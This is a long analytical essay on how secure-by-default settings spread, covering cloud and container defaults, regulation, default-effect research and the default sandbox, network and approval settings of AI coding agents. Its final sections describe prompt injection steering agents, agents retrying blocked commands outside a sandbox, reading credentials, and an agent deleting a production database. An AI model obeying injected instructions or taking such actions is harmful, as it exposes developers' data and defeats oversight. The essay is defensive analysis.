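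Sign-in attacks have changed in a similar way, although more slowly. In an adversary-in-the-middle attack, a fake sign-in page passes the victim's password and code to the real site and captures the resulting session. Attackers also persuade victims to grant a malicious application access to their mailbox, after which the attackers don't need the password. Datadog saw both methods in attacks on Microsoft 365 in 2024, but credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other sites, was still the most common. Multifactor authentication stops credential stuffing better than it stops other attacks, so many accounts evidently still lacked it and many attackers had no need to change methods.

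Version 2 of AWS's metadata service, the stricter version, has a comparable limit. It is designed to stop outsiders who trick a program into making a request, but malware already running on the machine can presumably ask for a session token as any legitimate program can. In 2026 Datadog described Shai-Hulud, a family of malware that spreads through hijacked software packages and collects credentials from the metadata service, among other places.

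Displacement reduces a default's benefit. If a default blocks a share *b* of attacks, and a share *q* of the blocked attackers succeed by another route, the real reduction is *b* × (1 − *q*). A count of blocked attacks leaves out *q*. Microsoft's 80% figure accounts for some displacement, because an account taken over by a new method still counts as compromised. But it doesn't account for attackers who moved from protected tenants to unprotected ones, which would raise the number of compromises in the comparison group and make the default look more effective than it was.

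### New systems and old ones

AWS's rules for instances and buckets, like Microsoft's for Azure storage, applied only to new resources. This avoids breaking anything that already works, but the protected share can rise no faster than customers replace their existing resources.

Let *s* be the share of resources that have the protection when the default changes, and *d* the share of the total that customers replace each year. If every replacement keeps the new default, the protected share after *t* years is

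1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)ᵗ.

Suppose 10% of a company's web servers and 10% of its storage buckets are protected at first, and every replacement is protected by default. If the company replaces half of its servers each year, 78% of them are protected after two years. Buckets hold data that nobody wants to move, so perhaps only 5% are replaced each year, and 19% are protected after two years. The buckets would need about 16 years to reach 60%.

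The formula is optimistic because it assumes that all resources are equally likely to be replaced. The machines that stay in use longest are often those nobody maintains. In 2024, only 10% of instances more than a year old required version 2 of the metadata service, compared with 42% of those launched in the previous two weeks. An attacker who searches for weak machines will find the old ones, so break-ins may fall more slowly than the average suggests.

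Old settings also become harder to change once other things depend on them. Brad Geesaman, a security engineer quoted in a Datadog report, says initial configurations "tend to have inertia". The same report found that 13% of virtual machines on Google Cloud were reachable from the internet, compared with 7% on AWS and 3% on Azure. Datadog suspects the cause is Google's default network, whose firewall rules admit remote-access connections from anywhere. Customers can stop new projects from getting this network, but the option doesn't affect existing projects.

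Vendors can apply new defaults to existing systems if they are willing to change those systems. AWS's block on public storage access has an account-wide switch that covers both existing and new buckets, though customers with older accounts still have to turn it on. The switch helps explain how coverage reached 79% within 18 months of the new default. Docker's 2026 profile update reached existing hosts as soon as their owners updated and restarted the engine.

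Microsoft went further in 2022, when Weinert (2022) announced in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* that the company would extend security defaults to tenants created before October 2019. Microsoft expected the change to protect 60 million more accounts. It emailed each tenant's administrators, then showed them a prompt at sign-in that let them accept, postpone for up to 14 days or opt out. Unless they opted out, Microsoft turned on security defaults after that period, and users had another 14 days to register.

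More than 94% of these older tenants kept it, a higher share than among new ones, even though a change to a working system should cause more complaints. Microsoft had started with the tenants least likely to object, those that had never used security defaults or Conditional Access and did not rely on older sign-in programs. The result shows that a vendor can change an existing default with little resistance if it picks the customers carefully. It is weaker evidence about large organisations with complicated systems, which are closer to the typical operator of a Kubernetes cluster.

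In November 2023 Microsoft announced a slower rollout for eligible tenants. It would add ready-made Conditional Access rules and leave them for 90 days in a mode that only logs what they would have blocked. Administrators could adjust the rules or turn them off before they took effect. The Kubernetes project recommends almost the same procedure for its filter, but each administrator has to start it.

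### Rules that require secure defaults

Governments have begun to make some of these choices for vendors. The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure regime has applied since 29 April 2024 to consumer devices that connect to the internet or a network, such as cameras and routers. Each device must either have its own password or require the buyer to set one. The rule is aimed at malware like Mirai, which in 2016 took over hundreds of thousands of devices by trying a short list of factory passwords.

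The ban removes a bad default without requiring buyers to switch anything on, so *r* should be close to 1 for new devices. Existing devices keep their old passwords, and people replace a camera or a router only every few years. No published study seems to have compared infections before and after the ban. Such a study would also have to account for devices outside the UK, which make up most of any large botnet.

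The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is much broader, covering most hardware and software products sold in the EU. It requires manufacturers to supply them with a secure configuration by default, except for products tailor-made for a business customer. The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024. As adopted, its duty to report exploited vulnerabilities applies from 11 September 2026. Most other duties, including the one on defaults, apply from 11 December 2027, so no study can have measured the effect of the defaults duty yet.

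The Act leaves open how strict a secure default must be. A manufacturer could presumably argue that a filter as loose as Docker's is enough, and perhaps that a filter can ship switched off if other protections are on. Technical standards will have to settle much of this. Products already on the market before December 2027 fall under the duty only if the manufacturer later modifies them substantially, so the law, like AWS's changes, will take effect through new products. The Act also treats open-source projects that nobody sells more lightly than commercial products, so a company selling a Kubernetes distribution could face a stricter duty than the project it builds on.

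The United States has relied on guidance. In April 2023 its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA, and several partner agencies published principles for products that are secure by design and by default. The agencies urged manufacturers to ship the safe configuration and to replace "hardening guides", which tell customers how to tighten a product, with "loosening guides", which explain the risks of relaxing it. In May 2024 CISA added a voluntary pledge in which companies promised to try to show progress within a year on goals such as wider use of multifactor authentication and fewer default passwords. The pledge has the same weakness as most of the vendor figures, because the companies that change the defaults also decide what to count and report their own progress.

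## Experiments and interviews on why people keep defaults

Most of Microsoft's customers kept the sign-in protections that the company turned on for them. The company's figures don't show why, but the reason matters when choosing a default for another product. If people keep a setting because changing it is tedious, many will turn it off once the vendor adds a convenient off switch, but the switch may make little difference if they keep the setting because they trust the vendor's judgment.

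The default effect is the tendency to end up with the pre-selected option. Psychologists and economists have studied it mainly in consumers, patients and savers, often by assigning the default at random. Security researchers have studied programmers and system administrators, who matter more here, but mostly through interviews, surveys and scans of finished software.

### Organ donation

In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. Of those told to imagine moving to a state where people were donors only if they signed up, 42% agreed to donate. The share was 82% among those who imagined a state where everyone was a donor unless they refused, and 79% among those who had to choose with no default. Changing the answer took one mouse click, so effort can hardly explain the gap.

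The researchers then compared European countries. In the four with an opt-in rule, between 4.25% (Denmark) and 27.5% (the Netherlands) of people had given consent. In the opt-out countries the lowest figure was Sweden's 85.9%, and most were above 99%. In 1998 the Dutch tried to persuade more people to consent by sending more than 12 million letters to a population of 15.8 million, but the consent rate did not change.

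These percentages are easy to misread because, in opt-out countries, the researchers counted everyone who had not refused, including people who had never thought about donating. In *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, Collins complains that well-known authors have presented the chart as showing the share of people willing to donate.

The difference in actual donations was much smaller. Johnson and Goldstein compared countries between 1991 and 2001, allowing for religion, education and transplant facilities, and estimated that an opt-out rule raised donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, or about 16%. An earlier study of more countries found a rise from 10.8 to 16.9. Both increases were modest compared with the near-total change in recorded consent, because families object, doctors hesitate and some organs match nobody on the waiting list. *Does changing defaults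 save lives?* (2019), a review of such policies, describes presumed consent as one factor among many and recommends that governments invest in the hospital services that recover organs.

Choosing to register as an organ donor may also carry more weight than failing to cancel a default registration. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite New England figures from 2010 to 2012 showing that hospitals recovered organs from medically suitable brain-dead patients 33 to 44 percentage points more often if the patient had registered. Registered patients may have had more willing families anyway, so registration may not have caused all of this difference.

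A system-call filter has an advantage over a donor register because it acts on every call, whereas a transplant also depends on relatives and surgeons. But keeping a default is still different from benefiting from it. Retention, *r*, corresponds to recorded consent, and the number of attacks stopped to the number of transplants.

### The size of the effect across studies

In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan, Johnson and colleagues (2019) combined every study they could find that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice. The 58 datasets came from 35 articles and covered 73,675 people, with between 51 and 41,952 in each dataset.

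The pooled effect, *d*, was 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 data sets where people either accepted or declined something, the opt-out version raised acceptance by an average of 27 percentage points.

For these yes-or-no choices, the researchers used a formula based on the arcsine. If *p*₁ is the share with the option under opt-out and *p*₂ the share under opt-in, then

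*d* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂.

If 10% of operators would switch a filter on, the average effect of *d* = 0.68 predicts that 38% would have it on under an opt-out default. If 50% would switch it on, the prediction is 81%. Microsoft's sign-in figures, roughly 9% under opt-in and 80% under opt-out, correspond very roughly to a *d* of 1.6, more than twice the average.

One likely reason the gap is larger outside experiments is that everyone in an experiment sees the question. An administrator may never learn that a setting exists, as happened to one of the Kubernetes specialists who sorted manifests for Rahman and colleagues. Johnson and Goldstein suggested that the gap between countries was larger than the one in their experiment because changing one's status in real life meant filling in forms, making phone calls and posting letters.

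The effect varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and in two, fewer people chose the option when it was the default. About 98% of the variation between results reflected real differences in the effect rather than chance. A vendor therefore cannot expect a particular product to show the average effect of 27 points.

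Defaults worked better for purchases than for other choices and worse for environmental decisions. Jachimowicz and colleagues suspect that people hold firmer views about the environment, though they did not test this. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) reports four experiments in which people with less time to decide relied more on a default that committed them to an action. This suggests that a hurried administrator installing a server will probably accept the installer's defaults.

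### Three explanations

Researchers usually attribute the default effect to the effort of changing a setting, the endorsement a default implies, or the default's role as a reference point. All three may operate at once, but they lead to different advice for someone shipping a security setting.

The simplest explanation is effort. Keeping the default takes none, while changing it takes time and perhaps some reading. If effort is the reason, fewer people should keep a default when opting out is easier, so Docker's one-word option for removing its filter should lead some users to remove it. Effort would discourage people from changing the default whether it is safe or dangerous.

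Under implied endorsement, people take the default as advice from someone who knows more than they do. A protection that ships switched off then looks optional, or suitable only for unusual cases. In *Do users change their settings?* (2011), the usability consultant Jared Spool describes how his firm collected settings files from several hundred Microsoft Word users and found that fewer than 5% had changed anything. Word shipped with automatic saving turned off at the time, and users assumed that Microsoft had a reason. According to Spool, a programmer had filled the settings file with zeros. The survey was informal and the story is second-hand, but Kubernetes users could easily have made the same mistake about a filter that the project left off only to avoid breaking old software.

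If people keep a default because they see it as the vendor's endorsement, the vendor's reputation and explanations should matter more than the number of clicks needed to change it. Operators who distrust a vendor would be likely to change more of its settings. A short note such as "off for compatibility, we recommend turning it on" should raise the opt-in rate, *a*, even though the default stays the same.

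The third explanation is that people judge alternatives against what they already have, and feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. An operator with no filter sees turning one on as risking a working system for a benefit that may never be visible, while an operator who already has a filter sees removing it as giving up protection. If so, a vendor should meet more resistance when it changes the default for existing systems than when it sets one for new customers. Most of Microsoft's older tenants kept the new package, which seems to contradict this prediction, but Microsoft had picked the tenants least likely to object.

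Jachimowicz and colleagues tried to compare the three explanations. Two trained assistants read each study and scored how strongly its design would have triggered each explanation. Defaults had larger effects when they looked more like a recommendation or more like the existing state of affairs, by about 0.3 standard deviations for each point on either score. The score for effort made no measurable difference to the size of the effect.

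Effort may still matter for software despite this result. The scores were guesses from written descriptions, and the two assistants agreed only moderately about endorsement and effort. The result for the reference point was also no longer statistically significant under a stricter calculation. Few experiments vary how hard it is to leave a default, but governments and vendors do so routinely. Chile, for example, replaced a tick box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement.

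*A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* gives effort a larger role. It found the largest effects for interventions that changed how convenient something was, but that estimate came from only three results and had a very wide margin of error. Defaults had an effect of *d* = 0.58, based on 14 results.

### Publication bias and the government trials

Defaults are a type of nudge, an intervention that changes how a choice is presented without removing any option or paying anyone. Many researchers now think published estimates of how well nudges work are too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect.

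The argument intensified after Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies and reported an average effect size of 0.45, which they later corrected to 0.43. Defaults had a larger effect than average, at 0.62. The researchers found signs of publication bias but considered it moderate.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data by combining several statistical models of how studies get published, giving more weight to those that fitted the data better. The overall effect dropped from 0.43 to 0.04, and they concluded that no evidence remained that nudges change behaviour.

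The letter is less decisive about defaults, which it reports only as part of a category called "structure". That category also covers changes to the effort an option takes, the range of options and their consequences. Its estimated effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, and the data favoured neither an effect nor its absence. When the researchers used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23, and the data were about three times as likely if there was an effect as if there was none.

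In the earlier example, 10% of people would switch on a filter that is off by default. If the filter were on by default, the corrected effects of 0.12 and 0.23 would raise the share using it to only 14% and 18%, while the published average of 0.68 would raise it to 38%. If the corrected effects applied to security settings, the case for caring about defaults would be much weaker.

In a second letter, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three other corrections to the same data and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They still named defaults as one of the few nudges from which people may expect large and consistent effects, citing the work of Jachimowicz and colleagues. Goldstein, who co-wrote the organ donation study, also co-wrote this letter.

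That work includes its own test for publication bias, which uses gaps in the pattern of results to estimate what is missing. Surprisingly, the test suggested that eight studies were missing, mostly with large effects, and adding them raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80. Perhaps researchers no longer bother to publish another confirmation of a strong effect. But such tests are unreliable when results vary as much as these do, and Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution. Applying the method of Maier and colleagues to defaults alone would be better.

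The other main objection comes from government trials. For *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the records of two American government teams that test nudges, including their unpublished trials. Across 126 trials and 23 million people, nudges raised the share of people who did what was encouraged by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The average in academic journals was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, which small samples made worse.

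This result provides almost no evidence about defaults, because the researchers left them out of both samples. DellaVigna and Linos explain in the 2020 working paper that government teams could rarely change a default and had done so in just one trial. The usual intervention was a clearer letter or a reminder. The researchers also say that defaults tend to have larger effects, so 1.4 points probably understates what behavioural science can do. For security, the result suggests that an email urging customers to turn on a protection will probably achieve about as much as a government letter.

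Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, found a similar drop, from 0.173 to 0.063, across 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and other methods. But Uri, Joe and Leif (2022), in *Meaningless Means #2*, object to such averages, corrected or not, because they combine results that have no common scale. This criticism also applies to the 0.68, which averages organ donors with shoppers and so describes neither group, let alone people who run servers.

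Vendors publish their own measurements outside journals, but these are also subject to publication bias, since a company would be less likely to write a blog post about a new default that achieved nothing. Still, the reported gaps between opt-in and opt-out are large enough that a real difference would remain even if they were considerably exaggerated.

### Users with something else to do

Security researchers reached a similar conclusion by watching people use software. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar asked 12 people to send a signed and encrypted message with PGP 5.0, a program for protecting email. The participants played volunteers in a political campaign and had 90 minutes. Four succeeded, and three sent the secret message unencrypted.

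Whitten and Tygar attributed the general problem to what they called the unmotivated user property. People use computers to send email or read web pages, and security is at best a secondary goal. A designer therefore cannot assume that they will read a manual or look for protective settings. The experiment did not test this argument, because participants were told to protect the message. People without such instructions would presumably do worse.

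Alena Naiakshina and colleagues (2017) came closer to a test in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* They had 20 computer science students write the sign-up code for a university social network. Half knew that the study was about storing passwords. None of the others stored the passwords securely. Some of them were using Spring, a programming framework with good ready-made code for secure storage, but developers have to opt in to it and these students did not. The group was small and the task was an exercise, but a later study by the same team found much the same habit among 43 hired freelancers.

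### Programmers and library defaults

Programmers rely on libraries, packages of code written by others, and each library has its own defaults. In *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*, Manuel Egele and colleagues (2013) examined the results by writing a program to analyse 11,748 Android apps that used encryption. They found at least one basic mistake in 88% of the apps.

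The most common mistake came from a default. When an Android app requests AES, a standard encryption method, without specifying how to apply it to long messages, the library uses a mode called ECB. ECB encrypts identical pieces of a message identically, which reveals patterns in the data. Forty-eight per cent of the apps used ECB because they had not named a mode, while 17% specified it. The scan cannot show why programmers left out the mode, but it seems unlikely that so many of them wanted ECB.

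For *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), Yasemin Acar and colleagues gave 256 Python programmers from GitHub a set of encryption tasks and assigned each person one of five libraries. Some of the libraries left programmers few decisions, which kept them from choosing weak settings. But poor documentation and missing features caused other errors. In a fifth of the working solutions, the programmers wrongly believed their code was secure.

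That result slightly weakens the case for safe defaults, because a library with good defaults helped only with the decisions it made for programmers. If it had no safe way to store a key, for instance, they had to invent one. Docker's filter has the same limit, since it cannot protect the host's files if an operator gives a container access to them.

### From consumers to system operators

Unlike the participants in most default experiments, administrators have technical skill, act for an organisation, and are called at night when something breaks. Any of these differences could weaken or strengthen the default effect.

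Skilled people can change a setting more easily, but they may not know it exists. Evidence from medicine suggests that defaults also influence trained professionals. In *Generic Medication Prescription Rates After Health System-Wide Redesign of Default Options*, Mitesh Patel and colleagues (2016) studied doctors whose prescribing software began to choose the generic version of a drug unless they ticked a box. The share of generic prescriptions rose from 75.3% to 98.4%. The doctors knew the drugs well, but most had no strong reason to insist on a brand. Administrators may likewise have no strong reason to change which system calls a profile allows.

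People probably find the default more attractive when they act for an organisation. After an incident, an administrator can more easily defend keeping the vendor's setting than choosing a different one that turned out to be wrong. One engineer's template can also configure thousands of machines, so a few people may determine *r* for a large company, and a survey that counts machines may be counting those few people's choices.

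Administrators have good reason to leave a protection off if it ships that way, and to remove one that breaks something. A filter that stops a company's payment system causes trouble within minutes, and everybody knows who turned it on. A missing filter may do no harm for years, and if an attacker does get in, customers bear part of the loss.

For *Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations* (2018), Constanze Dietrich and colleagues interviewed operators and used the answers to design an online survey, which 221 operators completed. Most had come across security misconfigurations, and most admitted to making some themselves. The operators blamed gaps in knowledge and experience, and working conditions such as having sole responsibility for a system, poor communication and unclear procedures.

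These answers fit the unmotivated user property fairly well, even though the operators were professionals, because security was one of their many duties and they were given little time for it. But the operators were volunteers, and their explanations include only what they remembered and were willing to admit. The method also misses some defaults, because operators can't report leaving a setting wrong if they have never heard of it.

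No study covered here randomly assigned security defaults to working administrators. The closest evidence comes from cases where vendors changed their defaults. The people who could opt out were often administrators, and most of them did not. Experiments on consumers explain why that might happen, but they don't measure how often administrators keep security defaults.

### When people leave a default

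People do change settings that stop them from doing what they want to do. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about security rules. The employees generally followed a rule when doing so took little effort. Each seemed willing to put only a limited amount of effort into security, and once they reached that limit they looked for a way around the rules.

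Programmers behave similarly with certificate checks, which Android makes by default to confirm that an app is talking to the right server. In *Why Eve and Mallory Love Android* (2012), Sascha Fahl and colleagues scanned 13,500 popular free apps and found that 1,074 (8%) contained code that weakened these checks. They then tested 100 apps by hand and intercepted the connections of 41.

In later interviews, some programmers told Fahl's team that they had switched off the certificate check because Android rejected their test server's self-signed certificate. Some then forgot to switch it back on before releasing the app. A developer who runs a container with `unconfined` to get past an error could make the same mistake, particularly if the command ends up in a script that others copy.

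People occasionally lose a safe default while trying to be careful. In *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, Martin Georgiev and colleagues (2012) describe an Amazon payment library that used curl, a common tool for network connections. One curl option was set to 2 by default, which made curl check that the server's certificate matched its name. Amazon's programmers set the option to "true", evidently meaning to turn the check on, but "true" counted as 1, which turned it off.

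The other departures mostly depend on how often a protection gets in the way. Let *p* be the share of deployments where it blocks something the user needs, *u* the share of those users who respond by removing it altogether, and *v* the share of all deployments where people remove it for other reasons. Then

*r* = 1 − *p* × *u* − *v*.

Suppose a filter blocks 5% of deployments, 80% of the affected users remove it, and another 2% of deployments drop it for other reasons. Retention is then 94%. At the same rates, a stricter filter that blocks 40% of deployments would have a retention of 66%. If an easy way to permit one extra call meant that only 20% of the affected users removed the stricter filter, its retention would be 90%. These invented numbers illustrate two ways a vendor could keep *r* high. It can test for compatibility, as Frazelle did with public Dockerfiles, or it can make a narrow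 exception easier than removing the whole filter. Docker put a lot of work into compatibility but fairly little into making exceptions easy.

*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-control, reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they were told about the nudge. This is encouraging for security defaults, since few operators want their containers to be able to reboot the host. A vendor can also explain a protection openly without expecting many users to turn it off.

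An unsafe default, such as a missing system-call filter, rarely interferes with anyone's work, so *p* in the formula is close to zero. Hardly anyone has a reason to look at the setting until an audit or a break-in. This makes an unsafe default easier to keep than a safe one, which gives people a reason to turn it off whenever it breaks a program.

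## What AI agent runtimes allow before the user configures anything

AI coding agents ship either with a default restriction profile or with none. They read and edit a project's files and run commands, usually on a developer's own computer and under the developer's account. Frazelle could test Docker's filter on public Dockerfiles before its release, but an agent's vendor has no comparable list of programs to test, because the model chooses each command during the task.

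### How a model's request becomes a running command

A language model only produces text, and the agent runtime turns some of that text into actions. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The runtime sends the model the request and a list of tools for tasks such as reading a file or running a shell command. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs, such as the shell tool and the command `npm test`. The runtime checks the call against its rules, runs the command and sends the output back to the model, which replies with another call. This loop can repeat dozens of times in one task.

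The model may choose a harmful command by mistake or because someone has steered it. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a comment in someone else's code, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user.

Runtimes limit the damage mainly with approval prompts and sandboxes. An approval prompt shows the user a proposed action and waits for an answer. A sandbox lets the command run, but the operating system blocks anything outside a fixed boundary. Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, says that its permission rules check the text of a command before it starts, whereas the sandbox still applies if the command does more than its name suggests. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration file contains, so a user who approves it may not know what the script does.

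Approval prompts also depend on users judging each request carefully. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products and found approval prompts in 15. They argue that dozens of requests per task turn users into "OK-button machines", and cite Anthropic's figure that prompts fell by 84% when sandboxed commands could run without approval.

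A sandbox does not check whether the user wants an action, so it lets the model delete every file in the project folder, which is inside the boundary. A person shown that command in an approval prompt would probably object.

Some products now use an automatic classifier to review actions that the user would otherwise have to approve. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, made this its default mode in June 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the product's documentation. Cursor immediately runs calls on the user's list of permitted actions and runs other shell commands in a sandbox where it can. The rest go to the classifier, which can allow the call, tell the agent to try something else or ask the user. Cursor describes the classifier as a best-effort guardrail and not a hard security boundary. The classifier reduces the number of prompts the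 user sees, but an attacker who can mislead the agent might also mislead the classifier.

### Writing, connecting, reading and running unattended

An agent runtime's default settings have to determine where the agent may write, whether it may use the network, which credentials it can read, and what happens when nobody is there to answer an approval prompt. Knowing only that a product has a sandbox leaves these questions unanswered.

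The sandboxed products have similar default rules for writing files. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Cursor both let commands write to the project folder and to temporary folders. Both block writes to some paths inside the project, most importantly parts of `.git`, the folder where the version-control tool Git keeps its records. That folder can contain hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically on events such as a commit. Zed, another code editor that now sandboxes its agent's commands by default, does not let the agent even request write access to that folder, because a hook would later run outside the sandbox. An agent can also put a harmful line in the project's ordinary code, such as a test, which the developer may later run in an unsandboxed terminal. Vendors cannot prevent this without stopping the agent from writing code.

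Network access determines whether a command can send out stolen data or fetch further hostile instructions. Codex, Cursor and Zed block it by default for sandboxed commands. Web search is a separate route, and by default Codex searches an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This reduces exposure to prompt injection, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

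Credentials get the least protection. By default, Cursor's agent can read files outside the project without approval, a setting that Cursor's *Run Modes* calls "System". Claude Code's sandbox, once a user turns it on, still lets commands read nearly the whole computer, including credential files, and Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to hide. Codex also allows reading anywhere by default, according to Vaughan's summary in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026). An agent in any of the three products can therefore normally read a developer's cloud keys. Blocking the network keeps a command from sending the keys out directly, but a single approved connection might be enough to leak them.

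Hosted agents can protect credentials better. OpenAI's hosted version of Codex makes secrets available while it installs a project's dependencies, then removes them before the agent starts work. Willison, in *How we contain Claude across products*, quotes Anthropic making the same argument, that nobody can steal a credential from a sandbox it never entered. Keeping credentials away from an agent is harder on a laptop because the developer's keys are already there.

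During an unattended run, such as an overnight job on a build server, no one is there to approve anything. In Codex, the user can turn off the prompts and keep the sandbox, so a command that needs more access cannot get it. In Claude Code, the `bypassPermissions` mode runs commands without asking. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so this mode can leave a run with neither prompts nor a sandbox.

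Even if the user enables the sandbox first, the model in this mode can retry a blocked command outside it without a prompt, and sandboxed commands can connect to hosts the user never approved. The user can prevent both with further settings. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says that isolation matters most when Claude works unattended or with fewer prompts, but the user has to set it up.

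### Six products and their default stance

Wang and colleagues sort products by what they do before any user configuration. An open default allows every action, a closed one denies every action, and a partial one allows common actions but not dangerous ones. A tiered default differs between layers of the same product.

The table applies their scheme to six products. The entries for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code come mainly from the vendors' documentation. Those for Gemini CLI (Google's command-line agent), OpenClaw (an open-source general-purpose agent) and Aider (an open-source programming assistant) come only from Wang and colleagues, so they describe the products as of April 2026 and may be out of date.

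| Product and date | Sandbox around shell commands | Writes without approval | Network for commands | Class in April 2026 | Corrected class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, June 2026, with changes up to 0.150.0 in August | On | Project and temporary folders | Off until approved or configured | Closed | Partial |
| Cursor, June 2026 | On where the system supports it | Project and temporary folders | Blocked until opened | Partial | Partial |
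| Claude Code 2.1.285, October 2026 | Available but off | None in its asking mode | Open to any approved command | Partial | Partial |
| Gemini CLI, April 2026 | Available, default state not recorded | None, asks first | Not recorded | Closed | Probably partial |
| OpenClaw, April 2026 | Available through Docker, default state not recorded | Depends on the layer | Not recorded | Tiered | Tiered, unconfirmed |
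| Aider, April 2026 | None | No limit recorded | No limit recorded | Open | Open |

Codex does not meet the definition of closed because, in a version-controlled project, its recommended starting settings let the agent edit files and run commands in the folder without asking. Its network access is closed, which is perhaps what Wang and colleagues had in mind.

They also describe both Claude Code and Gemini CLI as asking before every action, but class Claude Code as partial and Gemini CLI as closed. By that description, the two should be in the same class.

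Cursor stays in the same class, but for a different reason. In April, Wang and colleagues recorded that it edited files automatically and asked about shell commands. According to Cursor's *Terminal*, commands now run automatically in a restricted environment. Wang and colleagues also stated that no product relies on a language model alone to judge an action, which is probably out of date too. Auto-review, Cursor's new default, also covers web fetches and calls to outside services, which the shell sandbox does not restrict. The copy of Cursor's page published by Tech Dev Notes (2026) shows that Auto-review's classifier can allow such a call by itself.

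The scheme's larger weakness is that it gives approval prompts and sandboxes the same label. It rates both Claude Code and Cursor as partial, although an approved command in Claude Code can normally do anything its user can do, while Cursor's sandbox gives commands fewer permissions than the user has. The scheme also mixes defaults with settings the user chooses. Wang and colleagues list Copilot CLI's "YOLO mode", which skips all approvals, as an example of an open default, even though they classify the product's actual default as closed.

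They add that every public incident in their collection came from an open default. They name only one, the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025. Elsewhere in the paper they trace it to a sandbox configuration that granted write access to production systems, which suggests that the agent was sandboxed but the sandbox allowed too much. The incidents cannot show how much an open default raises the risk without a count of how many people use each product.

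### Codex's sandbox in detail

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, when a developer runs `codex` and accepts the defaults, Codex checks whether the folder is under version control. If it is, Codex recommends workspace-write mode, with prompts for anything that mode doesn't allow. If not, it recommends read-only access, presumably because the developer couldn't easily undo the agent's edits. Depending on the setup, Codex may also start as read-only until the developer marks the folder as trusted.

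On Linux, Codex runs the model's commands through bubblewrap, a small program that uses namespaces to restrict what a process can see of the machine, and adds a seccomp filter. OpenAI says the Linux sandbox moved to bubblewrap in version 0.115, though Vaughan names Landlock, another kernel feature for limiting file access. On a Mac, Codex uses Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandboxing mechanism, with a profile that matches the chosen mode.

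If the project is in `/home/ana/shop`, a command can read files elsewhere on the disk but can write only to that folder and to temporary ones such as `/tmp`. If it tries to add a line to Ana's shell startup file, the system blocks the change, even though the command runs under her account and she could make the same edit herself. Within the project, `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` are read-only. The last two hold the agent's own configuration, so a sandboxed command cannot loosen its limits by editing them.

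If the agent needs the network, for instance to install a package, Codex asks for approval. The developer can also permanently allow network access by setting `network_access = true`, which on its own gives commands unrestricted outbound access. To limit commands to named sites, the developer has to turn on a separate proxy, which is off by default. The proxy relays connections and checks each destination against a list.

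| `network_access` | Proxy | What commands can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Off | On or off | Nothing |
| On | Off | Any destination |
| On | On | Only the permitted sites |

The proxy's own defaults are strict. It blocks every outside destination until the user lists one, and deny rules override allow rules. It also blocks addresses on the local machine and private network, including the link-local addresses that cloud metadata services use to hand out credentials. But a developer can reach the internet by changing one line and may never learn about the proxy. Docker's `unconfined` has the same fault, because the quickest exception to make also removes the most restrictions.

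Two changes in August 2026 made Codex rely more on its sandbox. Version 0.149.0 removed the "untrusted" approval policy, under which Codex asked before running any command that could change something, even inside the sandbox. Users who had chosen it must now accept prompts only at the sandbox boundary or write rules for particular commands. Since version 0.150.0, Codex on Linux and Windows refuses access when the sandbox cannot determine whether a path is permitted, where it previously allowed it. The details of this second change are less certain because Vaughan's account relies on another blogger's guide.

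According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, a newer system of permission profiles, still in beta, also keeps file access restricted when a custom profile's file rules are missing or empty, and it produces a warning. In Kubernetes, by contrast, an empty seccomp field leaves a container with no filter.

Windows needed more work because the operating system's tools did not fit, so OpenAI wrote its own sandbox there. One of those tools, AppContainer, suits applications whose exact access needs are known in advance, which is not true of a coding agent. gVisor's developers made a similar complaint about writing filters for unknown programs. Like Docker, OpenAI restricted what any program may do instead of predicting what each one will need.

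### Claude Code with the user's own rights

Claude Code has a sandbox built on the same Linux and Mac mechanisms, but according to Anthropic's documentation, it is off by default. Until the user turns it on with the `/sandbox` command or a setting, an approved command runs with the user's own rights.

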